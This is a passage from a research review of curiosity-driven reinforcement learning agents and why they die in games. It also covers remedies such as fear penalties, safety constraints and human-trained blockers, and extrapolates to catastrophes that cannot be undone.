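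The same novelty bonus helped when combined with surprise minimisation. On the treadmill, a robot with both rewards walked with a better gait and stayed on longer than one with SMiRL alone. On the pedestal, a robot with both rewards learned quickly and ended up falling about as often as one with SMiRL alone. Berseth explains that the two rewards aren't exact opposites, because ICM rewards transitions the robot can't yet predict, whereas SMiRL rewards keeping to a familiar distribution of states. A robot can therefore try unfamiliar movements to find a stable one.

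Adding SMiRL to an ordinary reward for walking reduced falls during training, and starting SMiRL's memory with eight recorded examples of walking reduced them further.

### Seeking danger or failing to avoid it?

In Tetris, an agent can die often without seeking death. A hundred pieces contain 300 squares, but the board has room for only 40, so an agent has to remove at least 260 squares, or 65 rows of four, to survive. An agent that never clears a row can place at most 13 pieces on an empty board, so it will die at least seven times per episode. In TakeCover, too, an agent that ignores the fireballs will take many hits.

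The novelty seekers got steadily worse, which suggests that they learned something from the bonus that raised their risk. An agent whose reward had nothing to do with danger should keep dying at about the same rate as an untrained one.

In Tetris, an agent that looks for new patterns will probably learn to build tall, untidy stacks and keep the board fuller than is safe. There are 91,390 ways to fill 4 cells out of 40, but about 138 billion ways to fill 20. Gravity and the shapes of the pieces rule out most of these patterns, but a half-full board still offers far more variety than a nearly empty one. Losing brings back an empty board, the most familiar picture in the game. This suggests that the agent is drawn to the states that come before death rather than to death itself. Similarly, the RND agent in Montezuma's Revenge returned to skulls, but there is no report that it died on purpose.

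The TakeCover evidence fits several explanations. A fireball filling the screen is an unusual picture, so the agent may have earned a bonus for letting it come close or for being hit. It may have moved about in search of new views and run into fireballs by accident. Or the bonus may have faded until the reward no longer favoured one movement over another. Researchers could distinguish these cases by recording the bonus frame by frame as a fireball approaches, hits or misses. If the agent is seeking the hit, the bonus should peak when the fireball strikes, and the agent should step into the path of fireballs that would otherwise miss.

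A second test, like the one proposed for the Game Over screen, would keep the damage from each hit but remove the flash or explosion. If the agent then took fewer hits, it had been attracted by the visual effects.

### Agents that died to escape surprise

The appendix to the final version of *SMiRL* describes self-destructive behaviour in agents that minimised surprise instead of seeking it and had no curiosity bonus. In VizDoom, they ended the game as fast as they could because that took them back to a familiar starting state. In Tetris, they stacked pieces so as to lose early.

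The sign of the reward is part of the explanation. Burda and colleagues warned in their large-scale study that an agent with negative rewards will try to end the episode as quickly as possible. The SMiRL reward in Tetris is a sum of log probabilities, so it can never be positive. Even a perfect player receives a small negative reward at most steps, and losing the game early stops these penalties.

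A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. If a careful player keeps all the variation within the bottom two rows, those eight cells add a penalty of at most 8 × log 2, or about 5.5 per step, which comes to 550 over 100 steps. If a reckless player lets the stack grow evenly from empty to full, the penalty averages about 0.5 per cell, or 20 per step for the whole board, but the game ends after about 13 pieces, for a total of 260. If losing ends the episode, the reckless player's total penalty is less than half the careful player's.

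The result changes if the episode has a fixed length and the board empties after a loss. The reckless player then keeps incurring a penalty of about 20 per step, so its total over 100 steps rises to 2,000. Careful play totals 550 and becomes the better choice. The researchers' soft reset in Tetris has this effect because it clears the blocks but continues the episode and keeps the agent's record of past boards.

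In VizDoom, the researchers made the player invulnerable, a setting known as god mode. Fireballs could still hit the agent and count as damage, but they could no longer end the game. Because episodes also had a fixed length, the agent had no way to end one early.

The sign of the reward matters less in VizDoom, where the reward uses the logarithm of a probability density. A density can be greater than 1, so its logarithm can be positive. Even then, the agent can favour returning to the start. Suppose each of the first 100 steps of TakeCover, when there are few monsters, produces 1 unit of surprise, and each later step produces 5. An agent that dies and restarts every 100 steps experiences about 1 unit per step, while an agent that survives soon experiences 5.

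### What invulnerability does to the damage results

God mode makes hit counts easier to compare. Suppose a mortal player dies after five hits. If one agent dies after 10 seconds and another after 100, both have taken five hits, so they look equally careful by that count. If both are invulnerable and play for 60 seconds, the first takes 30 hits at the same rate and the second takes 3. Fixed-length episodes also ensure that every agent faces the later, more crowded part of the game.

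God mode also makes it hard to tell how a novelty seeker would behave if it could die. The scene in TakeCover becomes more varied as monsters keep appearing, so a mortal curious agent might have a reason to stay alive, as in Breakout, and learn to dodge at least the fatal hits. An invulnerable agent doesn't have this reason to dodge. If the novelty seekers also trained in god mode, as a fair comparison requires, the damage count may overstate how reckless they would have been in the ordinary game.

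Invulnerability also removed the surprise minimisers' incentive to die. They looked much safer than the curious agents when they were invulnerable, but they were the ones that hurried towards death when they could die. The comparison therefore shows only that minimising surprise leads to protective behaviour when the agent can't escape by dying.

Tetris gives a more direct count of deaths, since the blocks actually reached the top. But with a soft reset, an agent that dies loses only its current board. A surprise minimiser can therefore no longer escape later surprises by losing, while a novelty seeker immediately gets a new supply of patterns, beginning with the dull empty board.

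To measure the effect of these settings, researchers would have to train both kinds of agent with and without them and count deaths per 1,000 steps. Counting per step rather than per game matters because an agent that dies quickly plays many short games. The most informative test would be to run the novelty seeker in TakeCover without god mode. If it survived longer than a random agent there, the damage it took in god mode would suggest that it was indifferent to harmless hits, not attracted to death.

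### Were deaths counted in Adversarial Surprise?

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) states more generally that maximising novelty in environments such as Freeway, Space Invaders and Doom can lead to the agent dying, "corresponding to low reward". As this wording shows, Fickinger and colleagues measured the game's reward and inferred the deaths from it.

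Their method has two policies take turns controlling the same body. In the Atari and Doom experiments, the Explore policy acts for 64 steps and then the Control policy acts for 128. The Control policy gets the SMiRL reward, log p, for what it observes in the second half of its turn, which gives it time to deal with the situation the Explore policy left it in. The Explore policy gets the negative of that total, so it earns the most by leaving the body where the Control policy can't make its observations predictable.

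In a small grid world, the two policies' behaviour grew more elaborate as they competed. The Control policy first learned to go to a quiet room, and the Explore policy learned to take the body back to the flashing lights. The Control policy responded by closing the room's door, which made it harder for the Explore policy to get out.

Fickinger and colleagues compared their method with SMiRL, RND and two others in four Atari games and the Doom scenario TakeCover. They trained each agent without any game reward, then recorded how many points it scored. Their method scored highest in TakeCover and three of the Atari games, and SMiRL scored highest in the fourth, Freeway.

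The three games named in the claim differ in how much a low score says about death:

| Game | What a low score can mean |
|---|---|
| Freeway | The player crossed the road few times. A car only knocks the player back, and the game runs for a fixed time |
| Space Invaders | The player died early, or stayed alive but shot few invaders |
| Doom (TakeCover) | The player died early, if the researchers kept the scenario's usual reward of 1 point per moment alive |

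The claim is therefore plausible for Doom, possible for Space Invaders and mistaken for Freeway, where the player cannot die in the usual sense of the word. A count of deaths in Doom and Space Invaders would have shown whether the claim holds for those two games.

Fickinger's team also offers a different explanation for RND's low scores. Its performance often fell over time, which the team attributes to the bonus shrinking as more states became familiar. If so, the agent may die because it no longer gains anything by staying alive. The decline that Berseth and colleagues saw in Tetris and TakeCover could have the same cause if the novelty seekers first improved and then got worse.

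A low score can result from caution. According to Fickinger and colleagues, SMiRL scored low in the games other than Freeway because it avoided surprise by hiding from enemies.

The number of runs is also unclear. The caption to the Atari results gives five runs, with error bars for a 95 per cent confidence interval, but according to the appendix, the researchers ran six and compared the best three to measure best-case performance. Comparing only the best three is unsuitable for judging risk, because if an agent learned to kill itself in three of its six runs, all three could be missing from the graph.

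During the first 1,000 training steps in Doom's TakeCover, RND never reached either edge of the room, while SMiRL missed only the right edge and the two-policy agent covered the whole width. RND therefore had no early lead in exploration that could account for any extra harm in this game. This weakens a common explanation for the dangers of curiosity, that curious agents meet more hazards because they travel further, though 1,000 steps is very early in training.

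A theoretical result in the same paper suggests why novelty and danger so often coincide in unstable games. For an idealised agent that maximises the entropy of what it observes, the share of time spent in state i is

e^{h_i} / Σ_j e^{h_j}

where h_i measures how varied the pictures in that state are. Suppose a quiet corner has h = 0 and the middle of the room, with fireballs flying past, has h = 3. The agent will spend e³, or about 20, times as long in the middle. It would do the same for a harmless display of lights. The formula assumes that the agent is free to choose how it divides its time and that the variety never becomes dull, so it describes RND only roughly. It does show how an agent can learn to stand in the line of fire without any reward for being hit.

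Fickinger and colleagues expected the Control policy to avoid death because losing a life causes an unexpected jump back to the start. Burda's team had described the same jump as boring. Both descriptions can be right, because the jump can be surprising even if it leads to a familiar place. In the Atari and Doom experiments, however, the researchers wiped the two-policy agent's record after every lost life. The opening scene was then compared with a fresh record, so the jump may have caused less surprise than they expected.

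### Two opposite results in Freeway

Hugessen and colleagues also tested surprise minimisation in the Atari version of Freeway, and got the opposite result from Fickinger's team, who had found that minimising surprise worked best. Their surprise-minimising agent scored zero, while their surprise-maximising agent scored respectably, but below an agent trained on the game's own points.

The player earns a point only by crossing the road, so an agent that stays on the near side scores zero and no car hits it. Hugessen's surprise minimiser learned to stand still in the static maze, and it may have done so here too, which would explain its score of zero and mean that it had the fewest accidents as well as the worst score.

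The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Fickinger's team used PPO and shrank each picture to 20 by 20 pixels, while Hugessen's used DQN and a different network. In such a coarse picture, the player's movement might hardly affect the measured surprise. Neither team changed one setting at a time to test these possibilities.

Whatever the cause, the two results weaken the claim that seeking novelty leads to death in Freeway. An agent that maximised surprise crossed the road often enough to score well. The number of cars that hit it is unknown, and a collision in this game only delays the agent.

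### Agents that switch between seeking and avoiding surprise

Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that chooses between the two aims for itself. At the start of each episode, the program decides whether the agent will earn log p or −log p. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player tries different machines and gradually favours the one that pays best. The payment for an episode is

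f = |H − H_random| / |H_random|

where H is the entropy of the agent's states at the end of the episode and H_random is the average for an agent acting at random. A large difference in either direction shows that the agent has some control over its surroundings.

The agent learned to maximise surprise in the maze and minimise it in Tetris, where it survived as consistently as the pure surprise minimiser. In Atari Freeway, it scored slightly more than the surprise maximiser. Results were mixed on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. The agent matched one trained on the game's points in MinAtar's version of Freeway, but in Seaquest and Space Invaders the amount of surprise had little to do with the score.

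This agent chooses to minimise or maximise surprise according to which gives it more control, and that may not be the safer choice. Suppose random play gives an entropy of 10, the best surprise minimiser reaches 9 and the best maximiser reaches 15. Minimising earns 0.1 and maximising earns 0.5, so the agent will maximise, even if the extra entropy comes from injuries. In the butterfly game, the choice changed with the number of butterflies. When they were so common that a random agent caught many by accident, the agent favoured maximising surprise and learned to avoid them. When they were rare, it minimised surprise and caught nearly all of them. The same method could therefore make an agent careful in one version of a game and reckless in another.

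Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, had used a simpler rule. Their agent maximises surprise in the first half of each episode and minimises it in the second. It learns a separate set of skills in each half and can use both sets when it later has to learn a task. Their motivating example is a household robot that mostly does routine chores but may one day have to put out a fire. The method improved on earlier ones in VizDoom and on a standard benchmark for this kind of pre-training. During training, however, the agent switches halfway through the episode regardless of what is happening around it. If it dies in the first half, it never reaches the second, where it would have learned to minimise surprise.

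In July 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, proposed a single reward that should produce both kinds of behaviour. They object that switching changes the reward even when the environment stays the same, which makes the agent's target unstable. Their reward has the form

U = information gain − λ × remaining randomness

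Information gain is the part of the surprise that the agent can remove by learning how the environment works. The rest is randomness that learning cannot remove, and λ sets how strongly the agent avoids it. In an unfamiliar place, information gain dominates and the agent explores. Once the agent knows the place, only the penalty for randomness is left, so it prefers predictable outcomes.

The program estimates the information gain from a count N of past visits, using a bonus proportional to tanh²(1/√(N + 1)). The tanh² term is about 0.58 on the first visit and 0.01 after 99 visits. The program also suspends the penalty when the next few steps are likely to lead somewhere new, so that the agent doesn't avoid every random event on the way to a discovery.

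Furutanpey and Dustdar test the idea on 10-by-10 versions of the maze and the butterfly field, neither of which can kill the agent. In a game like TakeCover, their reward should lead an experienced agent away from fireballs if the hits are hard to predict. It would not protect the agent from a pit that kills the same way every time, because the first few falls would bring information and later ones would contain no randomness to penalise.

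## Which changes make curious agents safer, and what do they cost?

Researchers have tried to protect learning agents by ending the episode when a life is lost, penalising danger, limiting exploration to behaviour that a model predicts to be safe, and blocking fatal actions. Only the limits on exploration have had a substantial test with a reward that resembles curiosity. They greatly reduced safety violations but usually lowered performance somewhat. Most of the evidence for the other methods comes from agents that explored randomly, so it doesn't show whether those methods would work when a bonus draws the agent towards danger. In this section, "death" means the loss of one life, unless the text mentions game over.

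### Ending the episode at a lost life

The simplest change is to signal the end of the episode whenever the agent loses a life. In the earlier example, an agent whose novelty return continued after a lost life could gain from almost 40,000 deaths, but it could gain from only three if the return stopped when it lost a life.

Signalling the end of an episode when the agent dies discourages dangerous behaviour only if the signal cuts off the novelty return. The RND agent has a separate return for the score, and it danced with the deadly skulls in Montezuma's Revenge when it had few points left to gain. Cutting off only the score return would have given it little reason to avoid them.

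The protection also weakens as the surroundings become familiar, because the agent then has less novelty to lose. For the protection to work, the program must keep its record of visited places when a life ends. Stanton and Clune's agents made their suicidal leaps when losing a life erased that record.

The developers of DQN ended training episodes at each lost life in 2015, though they still tested the agent on whole games. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) accept that agents often struggle to learn what a lost life means if only game over ends the episode. But they recommend using only the game-over signal in Atari experiments, because agents should receive as little game-specific information as possible and the benefit of the life-loss signal is doubtful.

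*Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software research framework, found that the life-loss signal improved performance in some of the simpler games. It also cites earlier work in which the signal hurt performance in other games, partly because it kept the agent from learning the true consequences of losing a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has five lives, but the signal makes losing any of them look like the end of the game. The framework leaves the signal off by default. The paper's comparisons used DQN and two of its successors, all without a novelty bonus.

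The lost-life signal also gives away part of the task, which is a drawback in a study of curiosity. Burda and colleagues saw the same problem with the game-over signal. This may not matter to someone who only wants fewer deaths, but the agent may explore less, since agents found fewer rooms when their novelty return stopped at game over. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for lost lives.

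### Penalising danger

A penalty can discourage an agent from dying even when it has no novelty left to lose. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained a second neural network, the fear model, to recognise when a catastrophe is near. In effect, the agent then learns from the reward

r′ = r − λ F(x′)

where r is the ordinary reward and F(x′) is the estimated probability that the new screen x′ will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty.

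The researchers counted every lost life as a catastrophe. After each one, the program stored the screens from the last few steps as examples of danger and those from earlier in the episode as examples of safety. It trained the fear model on equal numbers of both. The agent therefore has to lose a life before the model can learn, but the program keeps the examples of danger permanently.

This permanent store addresses catastrophic forgetting. DQN learns from a limited memory of recent play, so once the agent learns to avoid a danger, examples of that danger disappear from the memory. The network then forgets that the danger was harmful, and the agent tries it again. A large penalty for dying doesn't prevent this, because the network forgets the penalty too.

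Lipton and colleagues compared DQN with and without fear in two simple environments and three Atari games. In Adventure Seeker, the player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it goes over the edge. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

| Environment | Fear radius | Result with fear, compared with ordinary DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 steps | Deaths stopped within 14 runs, while DQN kept dying periodically |
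| Cart-Pole | 20 steps | Much better performance |
| Seaquest | 5 steps | Higher score, similar death rate |
| Asteroids | 5 steps | Higher score, fewer deaths |
| Freeway | 5 steps | Learned to score, while DQN scored nothing |

In Freeway, the researchers counted being hit by a car as a lost life. The fear penalty seems to have helped because the agent scores only when it completes a crossing, while the fear model gives it feedback along the way. The penalty can therefore encourage exploration as well as limit it.

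The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to act on the warning. When the researchers first tried a short radius in Cart-Pole, the fear model in the bad runs reacted only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. Montezuma's Revenge poses a similar problem. Joe can't correct a bad jump in the air, so the warning would have to come before he leaves the ground.

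None of these agents had a novelty bonus. They used ε-greedy exploration, taking a random action with a small probability and otherwise the action they rated best. Lipton and colleagues think the Seaquest agent may have had a strong incentive to accept deaths in exchange for a higher score. An agent with a novelty bonus could accept them in exchange for novelty.

The size of the penalty is hard to choose, as an invented example shows. Suppose a jump over a skull takes five steps, each with an estimated danger of 0.2, so the penalty for the whole jump is 5 × 0.2 × λ = λ. The nth jump earns a bonus of 2/√n, and a new room on the other side is worth 5 to an agent that has learned of it. Discounting makes little difference over so few steps.

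| Fear factor λ | Jumping only for the bonus | Jumping to reach the new room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Pays 399 times | Pays |
| 3 | Never pays | Pays |
| 10 | Never pays | Never pays |

With λ = 0.1, the penalty is too small to outweigh a new bonus. If each jump kills the agent 2 per cent of the time, 399 jumps would cause about eight deaths. With λ = 10, the agent stays safe but never explores the room. To stop the dancing and still have the agent cross, λ must lie between these two values.

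The right size for the penalty depends on what the undiscovered room is worth, which nobody knows in advance, and it may change during training. The RND program keeps rescaling its bonus, so the reward for jumping can grow if the novelty of jumping fades more slowly than the novelty of everything else. A penalty that was strong enough at first could then become too weak.

Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much the penalty can reduce the agent's reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger at most a fraction ε of the time, the agent's average reward per step falls by no more than λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. But the limit is useful only if the best policy is rarely in danger. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to pass a skull to reach the first key, and the policy that earns the most from a novelty bonus may often go near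 deadly objects.

Saunders and colleagues confirmed that a penalty alone doesn't make an agent reliably safe. In Pong, they penalised the agent for entering a forbidden area at the bottom of the screen, by more than it could earn in a game. The agent mostly stayed away, but its rate of violations never appeared to be heading for zero. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden action kept varying, from about one in a billion to three in ten. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off learning and always took the agent's preferred action, which suggests that forgetting had caused them.

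Forgetting could cause another problem for RND, though nobody appears to have tested this. RND's predictor trains on the agent's latest experience, so it may slowly lose accuracy on dangers the agent has learned to avoid, such as skulls. The bonus for returning to them would then rise again.

Researchers are still developing penalties of this kind. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) uses a memory of earlier interactions to estimate how much fear a situation deserves. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adapts the count-based bonus into a penalty. Its program stores unsafe states in compressed form and raises the penalty as the agent's current state gets closer to them. This penalty could work together with a novelty bonus because it applies only near states that have harmed the agent. A new and harmless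 room would still earn the full bonus with little penalty.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) combines a reward for information with one for empowerment, which measures how much influence the agent has over what happens next. Being dead or trapped leaves an agent with little influence, so the empowerment reward discourages both without anyone having to label dangers. In an agent that stores its knowledge in a table, the combination balanced exploration and safety better than either reward alone. An agent driven by novelty could get stuck going back and forth between a few states, much like the agents in Montezuma's Revenge.

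### Exploring under a safety constraint

A large enough curiosity bonus can always outweigh a penalty for dangerous behaviour. A constraint instead rules out behaviour whose expected harm exceeds a limit, however much the agent would learn from it. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combined such a limit with a reward that closely resembles a curiosity bonus.

Their program keeps harm separate from reward. Each step has a cost c, such as 1 for hitting an obstacle, and the expected total over an episode must not exceed a budget d. The program also learns a model that predicts how the world will respond to each action, along with a measure σ of how uncertain each prediction is. During the exploration phase, the reward in state s for action a is

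r = ‖σ(s, a)‖

so the agent seeks out situations that its model doesn't yet understand. This uncertainty reflects missing experience and leaves out randomness in the world, so in principle a noisy television soon stops being attractive.

The program then uses the same uncertainty to be cautious about harm. It considers every model f that is still plausible given the data, and allows a policy π only if

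max over f of C(π, f) ≤ d

where C(π, f) is the expected total cost if f is correct. The program is therefore optimistic about what it might learn and pessimistic about what might go wrong.

Suppose the budget is 25. The program's best guess for the cost of a new route is 15, but one plausible model predicts 35, so the agent isn't allowed to take it. The agent can still explore similar situations on routes already known to be safe. If this reduces the worst prediction to 23, the new route becomes available. The set of permitted policies grows in this way as the agent learns. After a fixed number of episodes, the program switches from exploring to earning the task's ordinary reward.

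As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this method stays within the budget in every episode. The proof requires the agent to start with at least one policy known to be safe. The world and the costs must also change smoothly, so that similar actions have similar results, and the model's estimates of its own uncertainty must be reliable. Platform games fit these assumptions poorly, since jumping one step late can mean dying instead of landing safely.

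The researchers came closest to meeting the assumptions in a simulated pendulum task, where any speed above a set limit counted as a violation. They compared ActSafe with a version without pessimism and with OPAX, which seeks uncertainty without any constraint. All three explored for ten episodes, and only ActSafe had no violations. ActSafe and OPAX both covered the possible movements well, but ActSafe earned a lower reward than the other methods when it later had to swing the pendulum upright.

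For harder tasks, in which a robot sees its surroundings through a camera, the program measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. Networks with random starting weights can't predict danger, so As and colleagues allowed a warm-up of 200,000 steps, 4 per cent of the 5 million training steps, in which violations didn't count. They chose the warm-up to represent training under supervision, but the claim of safety therefore excludes the agent's early accidents.

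| Test | Safety | Performance or exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation with frequent rewards | Far fewer violations than the other methods | Slightly lower than LAMBDA, an earlier safe-learning method |
| The same three tasks with rare rewards | One violation of the budget | Much better than an agent that pursued only the task reward |
| Humanoid robot crossing a field of poles | Far fewer violations than OPAX | Competitive with OPAX |

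In the navigation tasks, the agent had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The budget was 25 per 1,000-step episode, so an agent could collide several times in every episode without exceeding it. The results with rare rewards are the most relevant to curiosity, because an agent without an exploration reward rarely finds anything to learn from in such tasks. In these tasks, the reward for uncertainty improved performance and the constraint held almost throughout.

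In one case the constraint even sped up exploration. The task was to swing up a pole on a sliding cart without letting the cart move too far from the centre. ActSafe explored enough to learn the task in 1 million steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. OPAX spent part of its time learning about positions outside the permitted area that were useless for the task.

This advantage depends on where the useful discoveries are. In the cart task they were all inside the safe area, so keeping the agent there saved time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to get past skulls and jump over gaps to reach new rooms. If every attempt at a jump has a 2 per cent chance of death and the budget allows only 1 per cent per episode, the agent may never jump, and safe practice elsewhere will help only if it lowers the real risk. The proof guarantees good results only among policies that the agent can reach through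 a series of safe extensions.

The practical version's safety also depended on its design. When the researchers used an older optimiser to enforce the budget, the agent exceeded the budget during learning despite the same warm-up. In another experiment, they trained the agent in one simulation and then changed its motors and the friction of the floor. Without pessimism and the newer optimiser, it didn't always adapt safely. Pessimism protected the agent but sometimes made it worse at the task.

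Researchers have since tried to reduce what such methods require. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) check each policy against a limited sample of plausible models instead of searching for the worst model. Their method has no exploration bonus and guides exploration through a constraint on uncertainty. They report safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on real robots. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) still assumes a cautious starting policy, but shows how to obtain one from existing data or a simulator.

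*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026) tested novelty as a sign of danger in a simulated task called FormulaOne, replacing a danger score from an image-and-language model with the RND error. Every run ended over its cost budget. The novelty score stayed so small that it changed the effective budget by less than 0.005 cost units, so it had almost no influence on the agent.

The experiment doesn't rule out the general idea. The RND networks received 44 readings from the robot's own body instead of a view of its surroundings, so an unfamiliar obstacle might not have registered as new. The RND version also differed in other ways from the version with the image-and-language model, and the researchers didn't measure whether novel steps were more dangerous. The skull-dancing agent's behaviour also suggests that a danger can still kill an agent after thousands of encounters,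 when it is no longer new.

### Blocking fatal actions

Another approach leaves the agent's reward largely unchanged and blocks fatal actions before they reach the game. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched a new agent play for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, called the blocker, to imitate these decisions and used it in place of the person for the rest of the training. They set it to block doubtful actions too, because a missed catastrophe was worse than an unnecessary intervention.

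Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 in every game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None, and the agent mastered the game |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | None, with no loss of performance |
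| Road Runner | The player dies on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Road Runner is the hardest test because the agent could earn extra points by dying and replaying part of the first level. An early version of the blocker worked well for 16 million frames. The agent then found a new way to die, by moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the coyote. That position looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

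None of the agents in the experiments had a novelty bonus, and the Road Runner agent found the blocker's weak spot by chance. A novelty bonus would draw an agent towards unfamiliar screens, where a trained blocker is most likely to be wrong. A blocker that is reliable for an ordinary agent could therefore fail sooner with a curious one.

In one test, however, the Pong blocker stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for going there. A blocker can evidently hold back an agent that is drawn to danger if the danger is easy to recognise, as it was in Pong, where the blocker only had to judge the height of the paddle.

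Blocking also works only if someone can prevent the catastrophe at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues chose their catastrophes with this in mind. In Montezuma's Revenge, a blocker would have to judge a jump before Joe takes off. If it blocked all doubtful jumps, the agent would survive but couldn't reach the first key.

The method's other cost is human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

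C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same examples from such an agent would take about 110 days.

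For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers considered a blocker that prevents fatal falls from ledges. They estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, watching them would take 347 eight-hour days.

Curiosity could reduce the time a person spends watching. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore systematically and meet many catastrophes early, since a lower ρ means less watching. If a curious agent attempted something fatal once in every 50 observations, collecting 120 examples would take only 80 minutes. Its attraction to danger would then be useful, as long as a person was there to block the fatal actions. Saunders and colleagues also propose measuring novelty to decide when a person needs to watch, for instance when the agent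 is about to enter a new room.

ThriftyDAgger, an earlier robotics method, used novelty and risk to decide when a person should take over, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). *UniIntervene++* gives most of the supervision to a second learning agent, which decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control, with a person as a last resort. Because this second agent keeps learning alongside the robot, it could adapt to new behaviour that a fixed blocker would miss.

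Researchers disagree about how much blocking harms exploration. Filters of this kind can make exploration arbitrarily bad, according to As and colleagues. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that the agent can eventually perform as well as one trained directly under strict safety rules, provided the filter is permissive enough. Both claims can be true, because the filter in the proof allows every action that a good safe policy needs. A blocker that forbids all jumps over skulls doesn't meet that condition. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, even approximate filters could greatly reduce violations while matching or beating other safe-learning methods.

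### Measuring safety and coverage together

Counting deaths can make a remedy look better than it is, because an agent that never leaves the first platform rarely dies. Dividing deaths by the number of rooms found doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an unprotected agent finds 20 rooms and dies 50,000 times (2,500 deaths per room), while a protected one finds two rooms and dies 100 times (50 per room). If the unprotected agent also died only 100 times while finding its first two rooms, the remedy ended exploration early without making it safer.

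A fairer comparison would record how many times each agent had died by the time it reached its second room, its fifth, its tenth and so on. A remedy makes exploration safer if the agent reaches each of these rooms with fewer deaths. If those counts stay the same but the agent reaches fewer rooms, it dies less only because it explores less. Researchers could run this test on Montezuma's Revenge with the same RND agent, testing one remedy at a time. They would also need to count how often each agent returned to a skull after it had stopped finding new rooms, since a remedy might stop this behaviour without reducing the deaths that exploration requires.

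## What do these cases show about catastrophes that cannot be undone?

The game reports suggest that a novelty bonus can draw an agent towards danger, but every agent in them could start again after dying. A catastrophic state does severe harm that nothing in the environment can undo. None of the games contains one, so any conclusion about catastrophes goes beyond what researchers observed. The strongest result on the subject is a 2020 theorem that sufficiently thorough exploration destroys or disables an agent with only one life, but the theorem concerns a different kind of exploration from RND's. In this section, "death" means a permanent end, except where the text mentions a game.

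### From novelty to catastrophe

The argument from the games to real catastrophes has five steps:

1. A novelty bonus measures how unfamiliar a state is, whether or not the state is harmful.
2. Agents rarely visit catastrophic states.
3. Catastrophic states therefore keep a high bonus until an agent has visited them many times.
4. An agent that maximises the bonus will head for them.
5. Without a reset, the first visit is also the last, so the bonus never has time to fade.

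The bonus formulas alone show that the bonus does not account for harm. Some evidence supports the idea that rare dangers keep a high bonus, since RND's bonus spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped, and Burda's team suggested rarity as a reason the agent danced with skulls. The evidence that agents head for danger is mixed, because the RND agent kept returning to skulls while the agents in the large-scale study avoided game over. The claim about a first and only visit is purely an extrapolation.

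The argument also has a gap, because RND calculates its bonus only for screens that the agent has reached. A catastrophe the agent has never visited has not yet earned it a bonus, so the agent can learn to head for it only if the states on the way there are rewarding. If the bonus rises from 0.01 to 0.1 to 0.5 as an agent nears the edge of a cliff, the value function, which generalises from similar screens, may predict a high return from one more step. An agent that plans with a world model could also be drawn to an outcome because the model's predictions about it are uncertain.

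The argument therefore applies best to dangers that look stranger as the agent gets closer. Thin ice under fresh snow looks like any other snow, so it would not especially attract a curious agent, although the agent might still walk onto it by accident.

### What the games hide

Death in an Atari game does no lasting harm because the game restarts, so an agent can die many times and learn that death is dull. The most reassuring finding about curious agents is that those in the large-scale study avoided game over, but that finding depends on these restarts.

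Running many copies of a game also obscures how much a death can matter. When the agent dies in one of 128 copies, the policy that controls all of them learns from it. A company with 128 robots could likewise learn from one crash, so the permanent loss of that robot would not end the learning. But harm to something that all the robots depend on would leave no robots to learn from.

A simple example shows what changes when an agent has one life. Suppose it can stay in an area that gives a novelty bonus of 0.05 per step, or enter an unfamiliar pit that gives a bonus of 2 and kills it. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth

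0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5

An agent that foresees the loss of all later novelty values the pit at 2 and stays out. An agent that can't foresee it treats the pit as one more new place, after which it can go on exploring as before. It values the pit at

2 + 0.99 × 5 = 6.95

and goes in. In a game, this agent would restart and could correct its mistake.

Suspecting that the pit is deadly may not be enough to keep the agent out. If the agent thinks the pit will kill it with probability q, it enters when

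2 + (1 − q) × 4.95 > 5

which is true for any q below about 0.39. The agent would accept a one-in-three chance of permanent death for the sake of the bonus.

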